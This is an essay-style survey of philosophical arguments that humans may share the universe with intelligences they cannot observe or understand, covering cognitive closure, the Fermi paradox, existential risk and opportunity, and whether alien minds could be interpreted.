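# Existential risk from intelligence that humans cannot observe or understand

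## What is the claim, and who makes it?

Over the past decade or so, several philosophers have argued that humans may share the universe, and perhaps the Earth, with intelligences that they cannot detect or could not understand. Some add that such an intelligence could destroy humanity or greatly benefit it. In *A non-anthropocentric solution to the Fermi paradox*, Rakić (2024), a philosopher at the University of Belgrade, uses the common example of worms. He points out that worms and bugs suffer the effects of what people do without perceiving people as they are. A person can kill a worm, and the other worms will never understand how it died. Rakić proposes that humans may relate to entities around them in the same way, and might feel the effects of what those entities do without knowing that they exist. In some cases, he adds, humans might not even feel the effects.

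In Florida's Apalachicola National Forest, bait collectors drive a wooden stake into the ground and rub a piece of iron across it, which brings hundreds of earthworms to the surface. To find out why, Catania (2008), in *Worm Grunting, Fiddling, and Charming*, let a mole into a container of soil that held 50 worms. Within an hour, an average of about 24 had fled to the surface, far more than came up under simulated rain. Recordings showed that the collectors' vibrations resemble those of a digging mole. The worms detect a real signal from the humans above them but respond as if it came from a mole. Humans could similarly attribute the effects of an intelligence they cannot observe to a familiar cause, and see nothing mysterious. The comparison is limited, however, because humans can test their explanations, as Catania did with ground microphones and control trials, and worms cannot.

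### The terms

The term "existential risk" goes back to *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which defines it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if humanity survived. Bostrom counts something as a risk if the best present knowledge gives it some probability, even if it later proves to have been impossible. His example is the fear, before the first atomic test, that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. By that standard, an unseen intelligence can be an existential risk before anyone knows whether it exists.

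An existential opportunity is a chance of a very large and lasting improvement in humanity's prospects. Rakić and Katić (2025) call it an "X-opportunity" in *Extraterrestrial and Other to Humans Unobservable and Incomprehensible Forms of Cognition*. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) had already named the chance of such an improvement "existential hope" in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, and suggested the origin of life as a probable past example.

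Rakić and Katić do not define intelligence. For their argument, it need only mean a capacity to form a model of one's surroundings and act on that model in pursuit of goals, whether or not the thing that has it is alive or conscious. Rakić and Katić confine their discussion of risk to living or sentient beings (those able to feel), although a machine that felt nothing might be just as dangerous. A superintelligence far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, but Rakić uses "super-intelligent" more broadly, applying it in a footnote to anything more intelligent than *Homo sapiens*. His statement that a multitude of super-intelligent entities almost certainly exists would therefore be true even if those entities were only slightly more intelligent than humans.

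The Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is the tension between reasons to expect other civilisations and the absence of any sign of them. The reasons are mostly numerical. Rakić cites estimates of up to 400 billion stars in the Milky Way and 7 × 10²² in the observable universe. Researchers have long searched for technosignatures, which are detectable effects of technology such as radio signals or the waste heat of very large machines. *A Brief-ish History of SETI. Part IX* (Williams, 2026) lists several signals that nobody has fully explained, but no definitive evidence of another civilisation. In June, Mogensen (2026) reported in *Search for alien technology on interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS comes up empty* that one of the latest searches, for signals from that comet, also found nothing.

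### Unobservable and incomprehensible

A worm cannot perceive a human being as such, and could not understand one if it did. People who discuss unseen minds tend to treat these two limitations as one. In 2024 Rakić wrote that humans may lack the "perceptive apparatus" to notice certain entities around them. When he and Katić reused the sentence a year later, they changed "perceptive apparatus" to "cognitive apparatus", which turned a claim about the senses into a claim about thought.

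But people can also observe a mind without understanding it. Sperm whales communicate in rhythmic sequences of clicks called codas, which researchers can readily record. According to National Geographic's *When ships are nearby, sperm whales change their calls* (2026), some codas function rather like human vowels, and scientists are still trying to decode them. In *We're now close to cracking the secret language of animals*, Pilcher (2026) optimistically describes researchers as "on the verge" of decoding animal communication, which means they have not yet done it.

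The reverse case is a civilisation that humans would understand well but could easily miss. In *Earth Detecting Earth*, Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025) calculated how far away an observer with Earth's current or near-term instruments could detect Earth's technology. Mobile-phone networks would be detectable out to about 4 light-years, NASA's transmissions to its distant spacecraft out to 65, and planetary radar, which astronomers use to study asteroids and planets, out to 12,000. Humans could therefore detect an exact twin of Earth 100 light-years away only by its radar beams, which are intermittent and point at one small patch of sky at a time.

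| | Humans understand it | Humans do not understand it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans observe it | A bait collector at work in Florida, whose method Catania explained | Sperm whales exchanging codas |
| Humans do not observe it | A twin of Earth 100 light-years away whose radar points elsewhere | A being that lives in additional dimensions of time, which Rakić considers possible |

Nobody can put a confirmed example in the last cell, because confirming it would mean observing it, which would move it up a row. For an earthworm, the Florida bait trade would belong in that cell, because the worm neither observes nor understands it.

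"Incomprehensible" can mean either what people cannot know yet or what a human kind of mind could never know, a distinction Torres (2016) draws in *A New Doomsday Argument*. In the early twentieth century, for instance, a few scientists had already predicted that burning fossil fuels would change the climate, but the data that confirmed it came only later. A chipmunk, by contrast, will never understand what an electron is, however long it tries. The whales' codas may well be something people simply cannot understand yet. Researchers have good hopes of deciphering them, so they give little support to the idea of a mind that humans could never understand.

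### Three grades of being unobserved

Something can escape observation to very different degrees, and three words help to keep the degrees apart.

*Unnoticed* means visible to existing methods but overlooked. On 24 August 2001 the Parkes radio telescope in Australia recorded an extremely brief and powerful burst of radio waves from far outside the Milky Way, as *A bright millisecond radio burst of extragalactic origin* (2007) describes. The burst lay in the archive for about six years until a student found it. *The discovery and significance of fast radio bursts* (2024) recalls that astronomers had already searched the data extensively, but for the regular pulses of pulsars (spinning remnants of stars) rather than a single flash. Observatories have since detected thousands of similar bursts, some in other old recordings. The bursts need not come from an intelligence for this case to show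 that a good instrument does not help much if the search assumes the wrong kind of signal.

*Undetected* means beyond the reach of present instruments, a boundary that has moved a good deal within living memory. A timeline by Sheikh and colleagues dates the first radio telescope to 1932, the first detection of X-rays from space to 1949 and the first detection of gamma rays from space to 1961. Detectors for neutrinos from the Sun followed later in the 1960s. Physicists first detected gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time, in 2015, although the waves had been passing through the Earth all along.

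*Undetectable* means that no possible instrument could detect it. The clearest candidates are events in extremely distant regions of the universe. Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, light leaving those regions now will never reach Earth. Nothing else leaving them can reach Earth either, so whatever happens there from now on is both undetectable from Earth and harmless to it.

The word "unobservable" is ambiguous among these grades, and in one well-known use it means none of them. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen holds that people observe only what they can perceive without instruments, a view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*. A living cell is then unobservable, although students can detect one with a microscope in any school laboratory.

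Arguments about unseen minds often shift from one grade of unobservability to another. Rakić begins with civilisations that are "currently unobservable" because they are very far away, and goes on to whole universes that humans have no means of detecting. Rakić and Katić write of entities that humans "(still?) cannot" observe and of others that are "fundamentally imperceptible". They recommend spending more on astrophysics and astrobiology so that people can learn to perceive what is still hidden, which makes sense only for entities that can be detected. They then grant that some entities will very probably remain imperceptible whatever science achieves. Their biological examples are even further from undetectable minds. They list microbes from hot deep-sea vents and very salty lakes among forms of life that are "currently unobservable", but biologists have found these microbes and worked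 out much of their chemistry. Popular accounts combine the grades in a single phrase. Hale (2025), in *New Answer To The Fermi Paradox*, describes Rakić's aliens as beyond "our senses, our scientific equipment, and our wildest dreams", which covers all three grades and incomprehensibility as well.

The argument relies on a slide from what people have not yet detected to what no instrument could detect. There is plenty of evidence that people overlook things and that new instruments reveal what old ones missed, so it is reasonable to expect more such surprises. But none of this evidence shows that anything exists beyond all possible instruments, because every example in it was eventually detected.

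### Who argues what

The main texts share a theme, but they argue for rather different things.

Torres is concerned with hazards in general, whether or not a mind causes them. Torres argues that human brains probably cannot form the concepts needed to understand some part of reality, a limit called cognitive closure, and that some of the things they cannot understand could wipe out humanity without warning.

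Rakić argues that humans see no aliens because of lasting limits on what humans can perceive, so the Fermi paradox is a paradox only from a human point of view.

Rakić and Katić adopt that explanation and ask what it would mean for human survival. They sort unseen beings by whether they are cognitively and morally superior or inferior to humans. They conclude that cognitively superior beings could be an existential risk, and that those who are also morally superior could perhaps be an opportunity as well.

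In the draft manuscript *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues from physics and probability and relies little on human cognitive limits. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", an entity or group of entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale of the cosmos, and that people who build superintelligent AI have reason to consider its likely wishes. In 2002, he listed destruction by an extraterrestrial civilisation as an existential risk, but considered it a distant one that people could safely leave to their descendants.

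### The steps the worry needs

None of these texts sets out the whole case for worrying about an unseen intelligence. Put together from its parts, the case needs five steps:

1. Minds exist that humans cannot observe, or could not understand.
2. At least some of these minds can reach humanity, or affect it in some other way.
3. Humans would not see the effect coming, or would mistake it for something else.
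4. The result could be final: extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of potential. (For an existential opportunity, read a very large and lasting gain.)
5. Something useful follows for what people should do.

The first four steps are claims about the world, and the worry requires all of them to be true. Its probability is the probability of the first step, multiplied by that of the second if the first is true, and so on. For illustration, if each step had an even chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be one in sixteen. A strong case for one step is therefore not enough. Rakić and Katić argue that the likelihood of a superior intelligence existing somewhere in the universe is close to 1, because the universe is so large. But that intelligence could be in a galaxy whose light will never reach us, where it would pose no threat to humans.

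The second and third steps are also in tension, because the more completely a mind escapes detection, the harder it is to explain how it could affect anyone. The worm analogy satisfies both steps only because the worm is poorly equipped to detect humans, who affect it through vibrations that an ordinary ground microphone can record.

The fifth step is a different kind of claim, because a danger can be real and still give no guidance. If nobody could ever recognise or influence a threat, knowing that it might exist would not favour one course of action over another. The texts that offer advice also disagree. Torres sees a reason to speed up science and to build a superintelligence that could grasp what humans cannot. Rakić and Katić want humans to improve their own minds and morals. Bostrom advises anyone who builds a superintelligence to make it a good citizen of a cosmos that others may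 already control.

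## Are there things that human minds cannot understand?

The claim that humans cannot understand some minds is part of an older debate about the limits of human understanding. Philosophers in that debate have mostly discussed consciousness and physics rather than aliens. If humans can in principle understand everything that exists, they can understand any mind, and the only unseen intelligences to worry about are those they fail to detect. But if humans are permanently unable to understand some things, an unseen intelligence could be one of them.

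### The case for limits

Many who believe that human understanding has limits argue from biology. The human stomach evolved to handle a certain diet and cannot digest everything. The brain also evolved, so it would be surprising if it could understand everything.

In *The Modularity of Mind*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) made a more general argument that applies to any mind, evolved or not. He argued that anything that thinks must have some "endogenous structure", or built-in organisation. Objects without it, such as bricks, have no beliefs. Fodor found it hard to see how a mind could have such structure without being restricted in what it can believe.

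In *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, Vlerick (2014) accepts that human minds have built-in restrictions but denies that these must put any truth out of reach. A restriction on how a mind represents the world need not restrict what it can represent. For example, a bat can find a fly by echo and a frog can find the same fly by sight, though neither can use the other's method. To prove a limit on human understanding, Fodor would have to show that there is some part of the world that humans have no way to represent, and he does not.

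The linguist Noam Chomsky divides unanswered questions into problems, which humans could in principle solve, and mysteries, which they could not. How parents pass on traits was a problem, which biologists solved when they worked out the role of DNA. Chomsky reasons from his theory that children learn their first language quickly because they are born with a grammar that fits human languages but not every possible language. Humans may likewise have an inborn "science-forming faculty" that suits some theories and not others, and alien scientists with a different faculty might easily find theories that no human would think of. But the comparison also suggests a way around the limit. A child could not pick up an alien language the way it picks up its first one, but adults might still work out the grammar slowly, with notes and recordings.

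The term "cognitive closure" comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn. His 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* defines a kind of mind as closed to a property of the world, or to a theory, if its ways of forming concepts could never allow it to grasp that property or understand that theory. Different kinds of minds can be closed to different things, and a property can exist even if a mind is closed to it.

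McGinn illustrates the idea with an imaginary mind whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. He calls it a "Humean mind", after the philosopher David Hume. Such a mind could watch water boil but could never conceive of molecules. It might notice that boiling needed an explanation, and would be permanently puzzled. McGinn thinks humans are in this position about consciousness. In his view, some natural property of the brain must explain why people have experiences, but looking inward reveals only the experiences and not their link to the brain. A complete theory would also have to explain what a bat experiences when it navigates by echo. Humans apparently cannot conceive of that experience, so they may be unable to understand the theory either.

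In a 1993 book, McGinn added a conjecture about the cause, which he described as a "stab" at a theory. He suggested that humans understand things only by finding simple elements and the laws by which they combine. For example, sentences consist of words joined by grammar, and solid objects consist of particles that obey physical laws. Consciousness does not seem to be made of parts like this. Vlerick points out that economics, epidemiology and climate science rely heavily on statistics and do not appear to fit the pattern, so it is probably not the only way that humans understand things.

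Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that there could be things humans cannot possibly conceive of, which some philosophers deny. He compared ordinary adults to people with a permanent mental age of nine, who could never grasp some truths that other adults grasp. There could be beings whose understanding exceeds that of ordinary adults in the same way. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, objects that this analogy makes Nagel's view seem natural but does no more, because Nagel never examines his opponents' reasons for rejecting it.

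Edward then gives an example that strengthens Nagel's side. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign. The players show on the board how the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, but the child cannot follow, even though the explanation uses only pieces, squares and moves, all of which the child knows. A mind can therefore have every concept it needs and still fail to understand an explanation because the reasoning is too intricate. This kind of limit is much easier to believe in than McGinn's, since nearly everyone has experienced it.

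### Wolpert's argument

In the essay *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022, revised 2024), Wolpert, of the Santa Fe Institute, asks whether human science and mathematics might be narrow in ways that people cannot notice.

Gram for gram, the brain uses more energy than any other organ except the heart and liver. High abstract intelligence has also been extremely rare in the history of life, while other complicated traits, such as eyesight, hearing and defences against microbes, have been common. The simplest explanation, Wolpert argues, is that the disadvantages of intelligence usually outweigh its benefits to an animal. If so, humans evolved little more intelligence than their ancestors needed on the African savanna. If a complete science requires a mental ability that was useless there and was not a by-product of a useful one, humans should expect to lack it.

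Quantum theory was also useless on the savanna, yet humans developed it. Wolpert explains this with a feedback loop. Humans had the minds to invent tools and the hands to make them. Some of those tools, such as writing, improved their thinking, which helped them invent better tools. But he suspects that the loop only enlarges the abilities humans started with and may never add a new kind.

He also offers a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. Every other species has lacked the ability to understand all of physical reality, so humans probably lack it too. The calculation uses Laplace's rule of succession. If something has held in all *n* cases so far, and nothing else is known, the rule puts the probability that it will hold in the next case at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With a billion species, the chance that humans are the exception is about one in a billion.

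However, the same calculation would show that humans almost certainly cannot do long division. The rule applies only when nothing distinguishes the next case from the earlier ones, and humans are known to differ from other species in their ability to understand things. A weaker argument remains, which is that it would be rather a coincidence if the first species on Earth to do science were also able to complete it.

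Wolpert's most original argument is about the form of mathematics, in which every proof is a finite series of statements and every statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite set. For example, "1 + 1 = 2" is a string of five symbols. Human language has the same form. Wolpert finds it suspicious that all of reality should fit a format that people developed for talking to one another. He suggests that an ant that could state the laws of nature only as scent trails might be just as impressed that scent trails could express them.

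A finite string can describe something infinite. Euclid proved in a few lines that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Wolpert grants that mathematicians have studied logics with infinitely long sentences, but says they can only "point at" such sentences using finite ones. Yet if people can point at something accurately and draw true conclusions about it, they have representational access to it, meaning they can describe it correctly with whatever tools help.

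One strict limit is that no ordinary language can give every real number its own name, because there are more real numbers than finite strings of symbols. This limit applies to anyone who uses such a language, however intelligent, and it matters little in practice. If a physical quantity had a value with no name, people could still measure it and write it down to as many decimal places as their instruments allowed.

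A paramecium, a single-celled organism, cannot answer questions about physics or even conceive of a question. Wolpert worries that humans may likewise be unable to imagine some equally basic idea that they would need to understand reality. He distinguishes this kind of limit, which nobody could describe, from limits that people can describe, such as their ignorance of events inside a black hole. Another describable limit is Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

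Wolpert's essay is itself a finite string of symbols, so if he is right, it may leave out something that would refute it. He replies that mathematicians did not stop trusting their proofs because of Gödel, and that the mere possibility of an unknown objection is no reason to reject an argument. This is sensible, but the same reasoning counts against his paramecium comparison, because the mere possibility that humans lack some unimaginable concept is no reason to believe that they do. He needs the evolutionary evidence to show that this is likely, and that evidence supports some limits on human understanding much better than it supports one this extreme.

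Wolpert is more hopeful about getting past the limits than his account of them might suggest. He mentions six possible ways:

- building a computer that can do more than any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer
- extending human thinking with brain implants and better external tools
- learning to communicate with whales, or perhaps with networks of trees
- making contact with extraterrestrials
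- designing more intelligent biological descendants
- building artificial intelligences, whose interactions with one another may soon become too complex for humans to predict

He expects humans to have successors with far greater mental abilities within 50 to 100 years, and suggests that humans could ask them whether there are things humans cannot conceive. Humans would understand a "yes" but could not easily check it. However, they could test whether the successors predict and build things that people cannot, much as mathematicians can trust a machine-made proof without following every step.

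### Describing what nobody can picture

The main reply to the pessimists is that they confuse two abilities. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), Vlerick and Boudry distinguish having an accurate theory of something from grasping that theory intuitively, which they treat as a matter of psychology. A person can do either without the other. Astronomers once had a good grasp of Ptolemy's system, in which the Sun goes round the Earth, but the system was false. A scientist could also have a true theory and find it baffling.

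Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn overlooks this last possibility. McGinn writes that the "head spins" when people try to see how a brain could produce experience. That may show that the correct theory would never feel satisfying, but not that nobody could find it. For closure to be real, the obstacle must also lie in the human mind rather than in the world, hold in principle rather than just for now, and be complete. Galaxies whose light can never reach Earth fail the first condition, because even the cleverest alien in the same place could not see them.

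Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, develop the distinction and use the terms "representational access" and "imaginative understanding". One of their examples is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Nobody can picture one as easily as a cube, but counting its corners (vertices) takes only a little arithmetic:

1. Two coordinates, each either 0 or 1, fix a corner of a square, so a square has 2 × 2 = 4 corners. A cube needs three coordinates and has 8.
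2. A tesseract needs four coordinates, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 vertices.
3. An edge joins two vertices that differ in exactly one coordinate. Each vertex has four coordinates that could change, so four edges meet there.
4. Sixteen vertices with four edges each makes 64, but this counts every edge once from each end. The tesseract therefore has 32 edges.

The same method gives 8 × 3 ÷ 2 = 12 edges for a cube, which anyone can check by counting the edges of a die. We have no physical tesseract to check, but the answer for it is just as certain.

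Quantum mechanics is a harder case because it describes the actual world. Suppose a particle can reach a spot on a screen by two routes, and with only one route open it arrives there one time in a hundred. Intuitively, with both open, it should arrive there two times in a hundred. Physicists instead assign each route a complex number called an amplitude, which has a size and a direction. To get the probability, they add the amplitudes of the open routes and square the size of the result. Here each amplitude has size 0.1, which gives a probability of 0.01 when one route is open. If both are open and the amplitudes point in the same direction, they add up to size 0.2 and the probability is 0.04, twice the intuitive figure. If they point in opposite directions, they add up to zero and the particle never arrives at that spot, although it sometimes would if either route were closed.

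Experiments agree with such calculations extremely well, but it is hard to picture what the particle does. The physicist Richard Feynman remarked that "nobody understands quantum mechanics". Boudry and colleagues add that physicists have not settled on one mathematical object to represent a quantum state. Some use functions that resemble ordinary probabilities but can be negative. Physicists do develop a feel for the subject, though. Beginners have to trust the calculation, but experts can often sense that an answer is wrong before working out why. Imaginative understanding therefore seems to come in degrees, and people can acquire more of it.

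Boudry and colleagues also object to judging what humans can understand by what a single brain can do without tools. Human eyes cannot see ultraviolet light, but instruments convert it into something they can see. No unaided scientist could model the climate, and probably no single physicist understands everything that went into the discovery of the Higgs boson, which took a very large collaboration. McGinn once compared thinking about such matters to flying, which humans should not even attempt, and Vlerick replies that humans do fly, in aeroplanes.

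A pessimist could answer that tools only add power, and that no amount of power helps a mind that lacks the right kind of concept. Vlerick's best counterexample is relativity. Immanuel Kant thought that human minds could conceive of space and time only as absolute and independent of each other. Einstein used mathematics to replace that conception with another. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago and reporting that humans would never understand curved space-time, because their brains had evolved for slow travel in weak gravity. They would have been wrong, even though human biology has hardly changed since.

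If there is a limit, Boudry and colleagues expect each advance to take more people, money and time than the one before, with no definite point at which progress becomes impossible. This is compatible with Edward's chess example, in which the reasoning becomes harder and harder to follow even though no concept is missing.

### Who has to prove what?

Boudry and colleagues argue that anyone who calls something a permanent mystery must show that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, would bring humans any closer to a solution.

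This is a fair demand to make of McGinn, who claims that human intelligence will "never unravel" the problem of consciousness. To know that, he would need to know a great deal about consciousness, the human mind and why the mind cannot understand consciousness. But he himself says that humans cannot have that kind of knowledge about consciousness.

The demand is much less fair to someone who thinks only that humans probably have some limits. Nobody can list all possible future tools, so nobody could meet the demand even if human minds were closed to a large part of reality. The record of scientific success is also less reassuring than it looks, because it consists of questions that people managed to ask. A part of reality that nobody could even ask about would leave no failures in the record. Boudry and colleagues grant that some areas of reality may never be fully represented. Vlerick and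 Boudry say in a footnote that they have refuted McGinn's argument but have not ruled out closure.

When assessing risk, it is more useful to estimate how likely it is that some questions are beyond human understanding than to decide who has the burden of proof. The history of science is a good reason not to declare any particular question permanently beyond us, but a much weaker reason to think that none are.

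### Deutsch's universal explainers

Boudry and colleagues suggest that human thinking may resemble a universal computer, which, unlike an adding machine, can do any calculation given enough time and memory. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch makes the stronger claim that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any other being could. His argument is roughly that the laws of physics allow a universal computer to imitate any physical process, including the workings of an alien brain. He concludes that an alien could surpass humans only in speed and memory, and humans can get more of both by building machines. Deutsch considers the idea that other beings could explain something humans never could to be little better than an appeal to the supernatural.

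The most serious objection is that a person can carry out a calculation without understanding it. If an alien's reasoning were written out as a program, a person could work through it by hand. At one step per second, without sleep, they would complete about 2.5 billion steps in 80 years, which a laptop can do in about a second. Even a person who lived long enough to finish might have followed the instructions without understanding the reasoning.

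Deutsch could reply that understanding is a kind of program, and that a human mind with enough help could run it. But the pessimists doubt that a human mind could do so and still be a human mind. Fodor knew well what universal computers can do, but doubted that anyone really thought the brain was much like one. Universality also guarantees only that a program for the right explanation exists, not that anyone will find it.

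With enough patience and paper, the child at the chessboard could check every possible reply and confirm that the checkmate was unavoidable. The child would then know that this was true, but might still not see why in the way the players do. Deutsch therefore has a good case that humans could represent anything a computer could, provided that physics is computable, but a weaker case that they would understand it.

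### What limits mean for danger

People do not need to picture a danger to protect themselves from it. Nobody can see X-rays, but a detector registers them and a sheet of lead stops most of them. Curved space-time is hard to picture, yet engineers allow for it in satellite navigation. If human minds are limited only in their imaginative understanding, an intelligence that people could describe but never intuitively grasp would be alarming, but they could still measure what it did and prepare for it.

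If progress slows gradually, people might need 200 years of research to understand a threat and have only 20. Deutsch holds that people can solve every problem if they have the right knowledge, but he does not claim that they will always acquire it in time.

Complete closure would be worse, because nobody can design a defence against something they cannot represent at all. They might still be able to represent its effects. A Humean mind could not conceive of a toxin, but after a few deaths it could learn to avoid a certain mushroom. It could learn this only because some of its kind survived. If the first occurrence killed everyone, as in the disasters that concern Torres, nobody would be left to learn.

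## Would a very different mind be unintelligible to us?

Even if human understanding has limits, other minds may fall well within them, depending on how different minds can be. In 1984, the computer scientist Aaron Sloman called for more systematic thinking about what a mind is, drawing on research into animals and computers, and wrote of a "space of possible minds" (Ball, 2022). Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, takes up the phrase in the essay *Conscious exotica* (RealClearBooks, 2020). Shanahan's space contains the minds of chimpanzees, crows and octopuses, minds that could have evolved on Earth but did not, and extraterrestrial minds, even if humans are alone in the universe.

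Features that always occur together in humans could also occur separately in other minds. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan imagines a machine that is aware of its surroundings but has no emotions and cannot suffer. People might easily understand how this machine finds its way around a room but have no idea what, if anything, it experiences.

### The case for common ground

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, thought humans could converse with aliens who wanted to cooperate. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he gives two reasons why such aliens would think similarly to people.

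Every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, and Minsky argues that to manage them it must have symbols for objects, causes and goals. A scene with 50 features contains about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) possible combinations of features. A creature that took in every scene as an undivided whole would never see the same thing twice, so it could not learn from experience. If it groups features into objects, it can recognise a predator it last met elsewhere. Symbols for causes help it find out which of its actions make a difference, and symbols for goals help it decide how to use its time.

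The other reason is what Minsky calls sparseness. He argues that the simplest useful ideas are few, and that anything similar to one of them is either the same idea or vastly more complicated. Evolution tries simple things first, so minds with separate origins should arrive at the same ideas. With his student Daniel Bobrow, Minsky explored this by listing possible Turing machines, starting with those with the fewest rules, and looking at what the first few thousand did. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols longer by one.

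Minsky also explains why nobody finds an arithmetic that is only slightly different from ours. Suppose that 139 and 145 were the same number. Subtracting 139 from each shows that 0 and 6 are the same too. Then 4 + 5 equals 3, and the sum of two numbers can be smaller than either of them. Arithmetic like this works for the hours on a clock, but a shepherd could not use it to keep track of a flock.

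Minsky hopes to move from arithmetic to ideas such as utility, and then to arrangements for trade. The mathematician Hans Freudenthal had already designed Lincos, a language for talking to aliens that starts with elementary mathematics and builds up to social ideas.

Minsky's case is good for arithmetic but weaker beyond it. He works through no other example in detail, and he calls his own arguments "very weak". Which processes count as simple also depends partly on how one writes them down, and an alien brain might not much resemble a Turing machine. He concedes that the reasoning may apply only to beings still concerned with survival and with controlling their surroundings. The concerns of more advanced beings might be unintelligible to people, although he expects that they would still keep account of time and space. This is a large concession because Rakić and Katić worry mostly about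 advanced intelligences.

### The case for different sciences

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher drew nearly the opposite conclusion in the same 1985 book. In *Extraterrestrial Science*, he argues that science comes from an interaction between nature and whoever investigates it. Aliens would face the same nature with different bodies, senses and societies, so they might ask different questions and answer them in concepts that people do not have. Rescher does not think that intelligent beings are bound to develop science at all. Whiteson and Warner raise the same doubt about even technologically advanced beings in *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?*.

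Simons's *A Philosophy of First Contact* quotes a passage in which the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford imagines intelligent sea creatures with a different science. They judge only whether one thing is bigger than another and never divide anything into countable units. They know nothing about fire or crystals, but the laws of flowing water are as obvious to them as gravity is to people.

Minsky and Rescher disagree less than they seem to, because Minsky is mostly discussing the basic tools of thought and Rescher is discussing a developed science. Aliens could count and still never wonder why things burn. The real conflict is over where the basic tools come from. If any mind with scarce resources needs numbers, then Benford's creatures could not build a spaceship without first learning to count. If numbers come naturally only to animals that handle separate solid objects, perhaps the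 creatures could build one without them. Nobody can settle this by observation, because humans have never met another technological species.

Minsky and Simons also differ over how much a few shared ideas would help us understand an alien mind. Minsky thinks two species could build on arithmetic. Simons points out that prime numbers are a long way from daily conversation, and people who knew an alien could count would still not know what it wanted.

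Rescher compares alien science to the human science of the remote future, which people today could not understand from their present position. But this comparison makes understanding alien science seem less hopeless, because those future scientists may well have much the same brains as people today.

### Could we recognise a mind that we could not interpret?

The American philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that anyone could ever have grounds for saying they had met a mind wholly unlike their own. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1973) begins with the claim that if people had evidence that they could not translate a series of sounds into their own language, they would also have evidence that the sounds were not speech. Davidson believes this is true but says it needs an argument, because otherwise it amounts to defining a language as something people can translate.

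His argument is about how anyone interprets a stranger:

1. To treat sounds as speech, a listener must credit the speaker with beliefs and intentions.
2. The listener cannot work out detailed beliefs without understanding the words, or understand the words without knowing something about the beliefs.
3. The only way to begin is to assume that the speaker is right about most things, and to match the sentences they accept with what is going on around them.
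4. A listener who succeeds will therefore find a great deal of agreement, and one who fails completely has no grounds for saying that the sounds express beliefs at all.

People do this all the time without noticing. A ketch and a yawl are similar sailing boats that differ in the position of the rear mast. If a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch go by and admires the "yawl", the friend most likely uses the word differently and hasn't misjudged where the mast is.

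One possible objection to Davidson involves a chain of translators. Suppose people could translate Saturnian and Saturnians could translate Plutonian, but nobody could translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how we would know that a Saturnian was translating Plutonian. If the Saturnian told us so, we might wonder whether we had understood correctly.

Davidson also argues that we don't understand what it is for a sentence to be true apart from translating it, so we can't make sense of an utterly alien set of beliefs, which would have to be "largely true but not translatable". He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth to pair each sentence with a translation that gives the conditions under which it is true. For example, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. This requirement is a good test of a theory about a language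 we can translate, but it is much less clear why it should rule out truths in a language we can't.

Thomas Nagel objected that Davidson was in effect limiting what exists to what humans could conceive. Nagel called this view idealism and thought it "crazily self-important" at first sight. He argued that general ideas such as existence apply more widely than specific ones, so people can sensibly suppose that something exists which none of their other concepts describe. Edward replies on Davidson's behalf that translating a sentence is not the same as understanding it. The child at the chessboard knows every word of the explanation but cannot follow it. Davidson could accept that some facts are beyond human understanding, as long as a human language could state them.

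The recent debate is about grammar. Matti Eklund, whose book *Alien Structure* is reviewed under the same title by Mahant (2025), thinks it would be a miracle if human languages already contained every possible kind of structure. Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, answers that people can always borrow. If angels use the word "flurg", we can introduce our own word for whatever it refers to, and we could even copy the structure of their sentences by matching our symbols to theirs part by part. Richardson accepts that understanding the result might take mental resources that humans lack, so people could have representational access without imaginative understanding. But borrowing a word doesn't explain what a flurg is, and matching the parts requires someone to know already how the angels' language fits together. The method would be useful if the angels were willing to teach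 us, but it would not help with a mind that nobody could interpret at all.

The idea of a mind that humans could never interpret is still coherent. Davidson concludes that we could not be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from ours, which leaves open whether such beings exist.

People could not identify something as a mind without interpreting something about it. If a spacecraft arrived from another star and settled into orbit around the Earth, people would infer that an intelligence had sent it long before they translated a word. They would already be interpreting, though far less than in a conversation, because they would be assuming that somebody had wanted it to get here. If a mind gave people nothing to interpret, they would probably mistake its effects for weather or noise.

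### Imagined aliens

People have usually imagined aliens as versions of themselves. *Imagining the Alien* (Djorgovski, 2025) gives a history of this habit. In 1835 a New York newspaper, *The Sun*, reported that humans with fur and bat-like wings lived on the Moon. The astronomer Percival Lowell later drew detailed maps of irrigation canals on Mars, which turned out to be an optical illusion. In the early days of radio, Nikola Tesla, Thomas Edison and Guglielmo Marconi all thought they had picked up signals from Mars, although the frequencies they were using cannot pass through the Earth's upper atmosphere. Marconi believed that the Martians were sending the letter M in Morse code.

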